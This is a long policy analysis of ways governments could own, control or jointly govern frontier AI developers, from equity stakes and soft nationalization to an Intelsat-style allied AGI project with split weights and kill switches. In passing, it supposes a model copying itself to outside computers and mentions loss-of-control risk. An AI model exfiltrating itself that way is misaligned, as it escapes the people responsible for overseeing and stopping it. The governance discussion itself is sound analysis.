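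*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had first pitched a government stake to the administration in early 2025. Trump called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing", and had already said that he should have asked for a larger stake in Intel. It is unclear what became of the talks after July.

Altman's main argument was that the public should share in the profits of AI. The sums per person would be small, at least at first. A $42.6 billion fund would be worth about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million Americans. If it paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get $5 annually. Even if the other companies' stakes made the fund ten times as large, the annual dividend would be $50, which would do little to support someone who had lost a job to AI.

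The stake would also do little for safety. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, sees it mainly as political insurance for the companies, since giving up a few percent may be cheaper than strict regulation or a breakup. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it fined OpenAI or delayed a model. Kalash's remedy is to keep the owner away from the regulator:

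- A separate public fund holds the shares, not the ministry that regulates or buys AI.
- The shares carry few votes or none, and any directors the fund appoints are independent people with a purely financial brief.
- The company gets no protection from antitrust law, safety rules or lawsuits, and no special treatment in public contracts.
- The government does not promise to rescue the company if it fails.

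These safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the president and Congress would still know that a strict rule would hurt the fund. They would also leave the government with no more say over dangerous models than it had before. The American Conservative's *Copying China to Defend America?* warns that the government's stake may have marked Intel as "too big to fail", which would give the chipmaker less reason to spend carefully. Investors might also expect the government to rescue an AI company in which it held a stake, even if it had promised not to.

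The government can get more control from a "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions regardless of its value. Washington obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, and used it to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A golden share in an AI company could give officials a veto over new models without a licensing law. But they could block a model without publishing a standard or giving reasons, and the Illinois case suggests they would also use the veto for purposes other than safety.

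### Soft nationalization

Under soft nationalization, the government gradually gains control over companies that stay private. It can station officials inside a company, demand seats on the board, approve large training runs, vet customers or take first claim on scarce chips. At the extreme, it could become the only distributor of the most advanced models. Each measure is a response to a specific worry, so the government can gain a lot of control without ever deciding to take over the industry.

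In 2008, for example, federal regulators took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private shareholders kept their shares. The arrangement was supposed to be temporary but was still in place 17 years later.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out three stages:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report what they are building, and the government tests it.
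2. **Conditional permission.** Officials control some training runs and releases, and decide who may use a model.
3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop classified models in secure facilities, and the government directs some of their computing.

A full takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

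The United States has parts of all three stages but has completed none. Companies provide most of the visibility voluntarily. In June 2026 officials controlled who could use two of Anthropic's models, but only for 18 days. The armed forces already use commercial models on classified systems, although the companies still decide how to train the models. The Cairo Review says that Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, officials can learn about a model, and perhaps restrict it, through the cloud company that hosts it.

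In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects this to continue whether or not anyone plans it. Officials respond to each scare with new controls and often partly reverse them later, but some control usually remains. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and wants solutions that distribute some of the power more widely. But no single step looks important enough for Congress to debate. With a licensing law or a public takeover, voters would at least know what the government had decided to control.

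### A national project with contractors

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a more abrupt change in *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to appear inactive until AI ability has made a few more large jumps, then to act all at once, as it did in the Second World War and the Covid-19 pandemic. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He thinks the arrangement could resemble defence contracting, perhaps with a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. A few hundred key researchers would move to a secure site.

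Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it would be the right response. He thinks no startup should be in charge of superintelligence, and that only a government has the chain of command and security needed. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner writes in the same work that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" in industry. Aschenbrenner makes this exception partly because he trusts American checks and balances, which he says have held for over 200 years.

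Dubach describes a forecast that the state would absorb the laboratories by 2027 or 2028. By December 2026 it looked about half right. The government had begun to pay attention to AI rather suddenly, and intelligence agencies now play a large part in AI policy. But the laboratories have not merged, Congress has not funded a government project, and officials have so far preferred orders and informal pressure.

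The contractor model is well tested. General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project for the Army, while DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Contractors still run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. At these laboratories, the government owns the site and sets the goals, and the contractor hires the scientists and manages the work.

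Such a contract would be harder to write for AI. DuPont had no other customers for plutonium, but OpenAI could sell almost anything it learned on a government project. If the contract allowed that, taxpayers would be strengthening one company against its competitors. If it didn't, the company would be giving up much of its ordinary business and would want a lot of money in return.

### Full nationalization

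Many people on the left want public ownership of AI companies because they distrust the current owners. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants it to own all of them. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) begins with a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission for AI to hurt up to 50 people. That reading is unfair because ordinary criminal and negligence law would still apply below the threshold.

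Ackerman's main argument is better. Some AI researchers say their work could kill everyone. If they mean it, their companies are risking other people's lives, and if they don't, they are misleading the public to raise the value of their shares. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but these people shouldn't own the technology in either case.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies, and that the owners should get nothing because the issue is sovereignty. Ackerman was responding to readers who took the column for a call to bail the companies out.

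This is a strong argument against the present owners, but it does little to settle who should run the companies next. A takeover in 2027 would put Trump and the security agencies in charge, and Ackerman does not trust them either. Someone who accepts all of Ackerman's complaints could support a strict licensing law instead, since a regulator can stop a reckless company without taking control of its models.

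France shows that a democracy can nationalize large companies quickly. François Mitterrand became president in May 1981, and by the following February France had enacted a law nationalizing five industrial groups and dozens of banks. His government had to rewrite the first version after the constitutional court found the compensation inadequate. The next government began selling the companies in 1986.

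It is easiest for the government to take over a company when the company needs money. In 2009 the Treasury got about 60% of General Motors in return for rescuing it, and later sold its shares at a loss of more than $10 billion. AI companies depend heavily on investors' hopes of future profit, so a crash could lead them to ask for a similar rescue. Kalash wants the government to rule out an automatic rescue in advance, so that taxpayers don't bear the losses after investors have taken the profits.

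### What could a president do without a new law?

People most often mention the Defense Production Act of 1950, but it gives a president much less power than Ackerman suggests. Under the act, the president can require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, and can direct scarce materials and services to national defence. The act also let the government requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to lapse.

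Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. He could probably have put the Pentagon ahead of Anthropic's other customers, which is the act's usual purpose, but his power to remove the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was much less clear. Federal rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would have argued that it had never sold Claude without those limits, and the Pentagon would have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. No court settled the question, because Hegseth used the supply chain laws instead.

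Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more ambitious use of the act, in which the president could make companies accept contracts for a government project and then direct computing to it. If the project took most of the advanced chips, private companies could no longer train frontier models, even though the government had not taken them over. She adds that the legality is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. For civilian goods, the president would also have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence, and that he could not meet defence needs in another way without serious disruption.

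Emergency economic powers are also a poor way for the government to gain ownership. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which deals with threats that come largely from abroad, lets a president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. That could include OpenAI's property, since its investors include the Japanese company SoftBank. But a freeze does not make the government the owner. The act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected Trump's use of the act to impose tariffs, which suggests that it would reject a bolder reading.

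A Cold War draft law lets the president seize a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, in return for fair payment. Congress wrote it for factories that make military supplies, so the government would have to persuade a court that a laboratory training a general-purpose AI model counts as one of these factories.

If no law authorizes him to act, a president might claim that the Constitution does. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and 55 days after the order the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

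Truman could have tried the requisition power that the Defense Production Act still contained, but his lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Court did not accept that as a reason to bypass Congress. In the opinion that later courts have relied on most, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to end strikes.

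A president who seized OpenAI on his own authority would face much the same legal problem as Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. His lawyers could argue that superintelligence is a greater emergency than a steel strike, and judges do defer to presidents in wartime. But Truman held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against him, and that might be enough time for the government to copy the model weights. The Court could order the government to return the data centres and delete the copies, but the company would find it hard to check that the copies had been deleted.

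### What could Congress do?

Congress has created a government monopoly over a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project from the Army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It made the commission the owner of all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons. Contractors still did much of the work, and in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence.

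A similar law for AI could make a public body the only owner of models above a certain level of ability, or the only one allowed to train them. This approach would suit AI less well than it suited nuclear weapons. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb factories, so it had almost no industry to buy out. It could also focus on controlling a rare material that is hard to produce, whereas AI chips are in commercial data centres worldwide and many people know how to train a model. A monopoly would bind only developers within American reach, and it would probably alarm China much more than a licensing law would.

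Congress would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property, which usually means its market value. At the March valuation, OpenAI alone would have cost $852 billion, about 30 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Borrowing that sum at 4% would cost $34 billion a year in interest. The government could not lower the price much by threatening the company first, because courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes. Ackerman's confiscation without payment would therefore need a constitutional amendment, or judges willing to abandon the long-standing rule that requires compensation.

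Even a compulsory 5% stake could count as a taking. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. A voluntary gift of shares or an ordinary tax on profits would avoid the problem.

The government usually doesn't have to compensate a company for rules that only lower its value. A mandatory 60-day wait before release, for example, might cost a company billions of dollars in sales, but the government would probably owe it nothing. Officials can therefore get much of the control a takeover would give them without buying the company, which is one reason to expect soft nationalization instead.

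### Could Washington afford a project?

The Manhattan Project cost about $28 billion in total, in 2025 dollars. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, about 26 times as much. Only part of that is for frontier AI, since much of it pays for computers that serve existing customers, and Amazon's share includes warehouses.

Comparing prices understates what the government could do, because the American economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of national income in their most expensive years. That would be about $100 billion a year now, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, which takes the comparison from Aschenbrenner. Congress could find that much, since it is roughly a tenth of what the country spends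 on defence, but the four companies would still be spending seven times as much.

The government probably can't start from nothing and outbuild the industry. It would have to hire the companies, use their data centres or stop them from competing. Hiring them would be cheapest, because their customers already pay for much of the equipment. A secret project that sold nothing would not have that income, so Congress would have to provide the money every year.

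### Talent, speed and political control

If the government bought an AI company, the researchers could still resign, because the Constitution forbids forced labour. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when its board dismissed Altman, and a government that seized the company could face the same threat. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized laboratory could lose its best people and fall behind even if it had all the computing power it needed.

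The government would struggle to hire top AI researchers, partly because of pay. The main federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, while AI companies pay their top researchers millions. Security clearances could be a bigger obstacle. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in America. Many of those educated in China would struggle to get clearance for a secret project.

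Contractors aren't bound by the federal pay scale, though the government normally limits how much of one person's salary it will reimburse. The limit was about $650,000 in 2024, and the law allows exceptions for scientists. Some researchers might accept less money to work on something they thought vital. Many did during the Second World War, when the enemy was obvious. A project under an unpopular president would have more trouble recruiting, especially if its purpose were military supremacy.

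NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that private investors can change plans overnight, while Washington "moves at the pace of an entrenched committee". The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since it tested a bomb less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge. The Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for returning to the Moon, fits NetChoice's view better. Congress wanted it ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022. Groves had wartime powers, one clear goal and little interference from Congress, and a peacetime AI project might have none of these.

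The speed objection also holds only if faster is better. Someone who wants the government involved because AI is moving too fast will not mind a slower public project, provided that private and foreign rivals don't overtake it.

Adam Thierer, in an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned with politics. He expects officials with a stake in AI companies to choose which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable. Companies would then spend their effort on pleasing officials. One of his main examples is the federal board that controlled U.S. airlines' routes and prices for decades. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to fix the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only solution was to abolish it.

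Thierer's greatest fear is for free speech. People increasingly get information from AI models, so an official who can influence a model's answers can influence what millions read. He describes how the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the war with Iran. A government with shares in AI companies would have more chances to apply the same pressure to them.

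Thierer's history is selective. The internet grew out of a network funded by the Defense Department, and government scientists have done a lot of good research since. The airline board controlled prices and kept out competitors, which a public laboratory working alongside private ones would not have to do. Thierer also treats small shareholdings, licensing and outright ownership as versions of the same mistake, although they give officials very different powers.

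The point about speech is harder to answer. Defenders of public ownership can say that private companies also face political pressure, as Anthropic found in 2026. But Anthropic could sue the government, and won in one of the two courts, whereas a federal laboratory can't sue the president who directs it. Public AI is least exposed to this danger, because people who distrusted the government's model could use another one. Full nationalization would be the most exposed, followed by a national project that replaced the private companies.

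### Safety features for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI development. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and proposes seven features after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. Each one depends on something that the government may not have:

| Feature | What it does | What it presupposes |
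|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Gets warnings from technical staff to leaders quickly | Tests that detect danger, and leaders who want bad news |
| Pause protocols | Let staff or leaders stop work, and require proof of safety before each new stage | Agreement in advance on how much risk is too much |
| Board oversight | Gives technical experts binding power over major decisions | An act of Congress, and members whom a president can't easily remove |
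| Audit and risk monitoring | Has separate teams check the project and estimate the chance of catastrophe | A way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises such as theft, attack or an internal power grab | Good intelligence about secret foreign projects |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check an international agreement, perhaps with devices on chips | Another government willing to negotiate |
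| Automated research plan | Limits what AI may do when it helps to build better AI | People who can still follow the AI's work |

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time effective computing (chips and algorithms together) grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025, OpenAI's own framework called for tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. A hundredfold increase would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. She also wants staff to report an ability well before it becomes dangerous enough to stop the project, so that leaders have time to decide.

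She suggests copying CRITIC for urgent warnings. American agencies have used this system since 1959 to send news of a threat straight to top officials. In its first year, it cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Speed would matter just as much if a model began copying itself to outside computers. But CRITIC carries news about foreign enemies, which a president usually wants to hear, and the head of an AI project may be less eager to report that the project has failed.

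Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to keep assessing how hard it is to control AI more capable than people, and to abandon their main goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows they can't do it safely. She wants a plan for how the United States would use its advantage if the project succeeds, without violence and without taking away rivals' sovereignty. She admits that such a plan may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

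To stop a government AI project, its director would have to tell Congress that tens of billions of dollars had produced something too dangerous to finish, while intelligence agencies were reporting that China was still trying to build it. A private company could at least have a regulator with no stake in its success, whereas the officials responsible for stopping a government project would work for the president who ordered it.

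## Could allies or an international body share the role?

Allies that shared control of frontier AI could oppose a dangerous plan without fear that an American president would dismiss them. They could also pay part of the cost and give people outside the United States some say over a risk they already bear. But the US government would have to share control of a technology it wants to dominate, and partners with real power could block decisions or leak secrets.

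### Four institutions and one supply of chips

In 2024 the Cambridge researcher Belfield proposed four institutions that reinforce one another:

1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies tell their government before they train a very large model and assess its risks. Governments could later require approval before training and before release.
2. **An International AI Agency.** This would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It would set safety standards, check compliance and help members benefit from AI.
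3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** This would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed the agency's checks.
4. **An allied public-private partnership.** The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train the largest models together.

The proposal uses access to chips as the incentive throughout. A company that broke domestic rules couldn't buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and a country that refused inspections couldn't import them. The partnership could get first choice of each new generation of chips, giving companies a reason to join. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. Belfield thinks a registry of chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft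 and Meta.

Belfield expected American export controls to last because both parties supported them. But Washington now lets Nvidia sell some good chips to China without requiring inspections, so China has less reason to accept inspections. Belfield also concedes that his plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

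### What could inspectors do?

An agency like the IAEA would leave model weights with the companies or governments that trained them. Each member country has one vote in the IAEA's General Conference, but a 35-member board makes many of the important decisions. Member countries get help with civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, gained its powers slowly. Its safeguards are checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons, and at first they covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Countries agreed on standard inspection terms only in the early 1970s, and even then inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared. Inspectors learned the size of Iraq's secret 1980s weapons programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

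The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the other four recognized nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, Brazil would have to admit inspectors to its data centres, but the United States and China, where most frontier training happens, would not. An AI agency would need to inspect the leading countries first. Without US participation, it could write standards and inspect its own members, but it couldn't enter most of the relevant data centres.

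Barnett and Scher think the most important international task is to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means for governments to halt dangerous AI work together. A government could help build one without wanting to use it yet. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting tyranny, and a coordinated halt as low-risk for loss of control and war but medium-risk for lasting tyranny. These ratings are their own judgement, and they admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would not be a complete strategy.

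### Why prefer an allied project?

Belfield ranks three kinds of project from best (1) to worst (3):

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its operator to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield argues that several democracies together would have more right to make decisions for the world than one country or company. They would also control nearly the whole supply of advanced chips, so they could take more time over safety. An adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, since an American president would have to persuade the allies in secret. The joint project would also produce risk assessments for its members and could show edited versions to China.

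The rankings are one researcher's opinion, and an allied project's six good scores matter little if nobody can set it up. Belfield also expects the United States to make the decisions, with its partners informed or consulted but given no formal votes. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies, so Washington would control the original weights. The partnership might still send copies to licensed organizations in other member countries or give them online access.

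This makes the project easier to misuse than the table suggests. Allies could complain or leave, but leaving might not stop a president quickly. The Dutch government could block new deliveries of ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

Belfield's main comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost. Turkey was one of these partners and made parts for the aircraft, but the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Washington had a serious security reason, but the case shows that a partner can pay for years and still lose access.

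### A joint laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more equal model. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the governing council. The United States takes part in experiments without being a member, so a large scientific laboratory can work without American leadership.

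CERN does no military work and publishes its results. This suits particle physics, but publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would make the model available to everyone. A joint AI laboratory could keep its weights secret, or publish only safety research and weaker models. In return for funding the laboratory, members would get computing power and research they could not afford alone.

Funding is a larger problem for a laboratory meant to build frontier models. CERN's annual budget is less than $2 billion, while four American companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Belfield cites a report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year. That much could support an excellent safety laboratory, but it would probably not keep a general-purpose developer at the frontier.

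Allies could contribute more to a project without Washington. Belfield imagines one that combines Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it second-best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence. The project would also have to replace American chip designs or persuade Washington to keep supplying them.

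### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is a closer precedent for a commercial technology under American leadership. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned its own international network, which would mainly have served rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted one that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries.

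The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding terms from August 1964:

- Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid toward an estimated cost of $200 million. Their votes matched their shares.
- COMSAT managed the system for a committee of members.
- Most decisions needed a simple majority of the votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite and the budget, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5%.
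- If the committee was deadlocked for 60 days on certain early decisions, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5%.
- Contracts went to the best offer. The managers spread work among the members only when offers were equally good.
- Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank to make room.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly the 8.5% needed to help the United States overcome European opposition after 60 days. But the United States still needed some allied support.

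The study gives the initial American share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%. Those figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 17% cut would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%. Histories of Intelsat usually give the initial share as 61%, which would fall to 50.6%. With either initial share, the other members couldn't make a major decision without the United States.

The United States got this early control by promising to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped its share of the votes at 40%, however much it used the system. COMSAT gave up management by 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also created an assembly where each country had one vote, though on general policy the assembly could only make recommendations. Members could set up separate regional systems more easily. Intelsat later lost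 business to these systems and to fibre-optic cables, and it became an ordinary private company in 2001.

Intelsat achieved its founders' aims. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, though the founding agreement had aimed for late 1967. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but sharing one gave it political influence and access to foreign ground stations. Forethought concludes that the United States might also gain from sharing AGI, and that a small group could start quickly under temporary terms.

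Allies could demand better terms under this plan than they got in Intelsat, because the United States depends on them for chips much more than it did for satellites. But Washington would be more reluctant to share a general-purpose AI model, because the same model can do both office work and military planning, whereas armed forces could run their own satellites separately from Intelsat.

### An Intelsat for AGI

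Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on Intelsat. The author presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop the models.

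The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to new members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, publishing its weights or changing its basic goals would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

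The treaty should protect the second condition especially well, because the United States could reach a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and only votes that countries could cast counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the second condition, it would still need five other founders to agree.

Each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, with kill switches that every founder's leaders could use. These measures are supposed to stop the US government from taking over once the project has built AGI.

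It is unclear how well split weights and kill switches would work. The chips have to use the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building that houses the chips might find a way to copy the weights. The government could also disconnect the kill switches before its partners noticed. Forethought itself recommends splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

The United States would gain money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its partners would get access to AGI and a say in its use, instead of depending on what Washington chose to give them. Without the United States, the other founders could still build a smaller project or threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but they would lose most of the plan's computing power.

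The timing of Intelsat's bargain would be a serious problem in an AI agreement. Allies accepted American control of satellites for a few years because they expected to gain influence later. The draft AGI treaty would delay permanent terms until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. If AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage, the allies might have no bargaining power left by then, so they would need strong protections from the start.

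Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. In 2024, it compared one Western project with several and concluded that centralization was probably bad overall. An allied project would partly address that concern because no single government would fully control it. But it would still remove the competitors that might expose its abuses, and Forethought also worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions. The project might also bring AGI sooner, since it would train models three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would. Forethought accepts this in return for more control over the final steps.

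### What if China stayed out?

Belfield thinks an AI agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could prevent its members from undercutting one another on safety, but it couldn't tell them what Chinese developers were doing. Members might then relax their own rules for fear of falling behind.

A joint project would put more pressure on China. Belfield thinks a country that couldn't win the race would have to accept American dominance, make a deal or threaten to attack. He expects allied involvement to reassure China, but China might see a project that combined the United States, Japan and most of the world's chip industry as more dangerous than an American project alone.

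Forethought would encourage China to join later and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Nonmember countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the project and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Nonmembers that kept training them would lose AI-related trade.

Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China's free share would be about 0.9% of the project, compared with 52% for the United States. China could buy more, but it would be giving up its own frontier industry in return for a promise from its main rival. That promise would be worth much more if China could check it, so a joint project would still need verification similar to what a treaty between the United States and China would require.

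China could also lead a rival group. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own organization, Intersputnik, which stayed small. China is a stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

### What exists in 2026?

The United Nations has two new bodies on AI, but neither can inspect a company or stop a model. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. The panel summarizes evidence and does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only civilian AI, so they leave out some of the most serious dangers to global security.

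The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, but 117 countries approved it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The panel doesn't need American permission to give countries that lack their own experts a common account of the risks.

National AI institutes cooperate on more technical work through an international network, which ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched in November 2024. The members have run joint tests to see how different languages and methods affect the results. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". An inspection agency could base its standards on common testing methods. But the network can't make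 companies provide models, and Washington can easily weaken it, as the White House showed when it asked companies to delay Britain's access.

Middle powers, such as Canada, France and South Korea, are also trying to depend less on American models. They had reasons to do so before the US government cut off allied users in June 2026. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. That September, ASML led an investment in Mistral, a French developer, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus. South Korea chose five teams to build national models.

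These efforts reduce dependence on American models more than on American chips. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 South Korea arranged to buy more than 260,000 of them. A model somewhat behind the frontier can handle tax forms or translate laws, but it may not find the software flaws that the newest models can exploit. Countries can also use open Chinese models, though they would then depend on China for future versions.

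Middle powers can eventually build substitutes for technology that the United States restricts, as European countries did with satellite launchers. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch a Franco-German satellite called Symphonie only if it didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This encouraged European countries to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. The restriction gave Washington several years of control but also helped to create a competitor.

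Middle powers could bargain together before they had built a full substitute. European countries negotiated with the United States as a group over Intelsat and probably got more influence than they would have separately. Forethought recommends that democracies band together in the same way before talks on AGI.

### Too slow, too leaky, too easy to block?

International organizations are often slow. The permanent Intelsat agreement took effect three years after its target date. If AI companies release new models every few months, a treaty could be out of date before enough countries approve it. But Intelsat's founders reached their temporary agreement within two years of the American law that created COMSAT. A small group could first agree on emergency contacts, testing methods and a temporary pause, and leave ownership and profits until later.

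Including partners also gives spies more ways in. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, joined it with a group of British scientists. American citizens spied on the project too, so excluding foreigners would not have kept it secret. Splitting a model's encrypted weights among the founders would make stored copies harder to steal, because a thief would need six parts. Sending complete copies to several countries would make theft easier, and giving those countries online access instead would be safer. Belfield would have American agencies run security for the AI project, but this would also give Washington more control over it.

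The objection about vetoes depends on what a country can block. Blocking the release of a dangerous model delays its benefits, whereas blocking an emergency shutdown lets the danger continue. A project should therefore need broad agreement to release a model but only a few members to stop one. The kill switches in Forethought's plan might let a single leader stop everything, which would help against an American takeover but would also let that leader demand unrelated favours, such as lower tariffs. Requiring any two or three founders to act together would make such blackmail harder while still letting them stop the project without Washington's consent.
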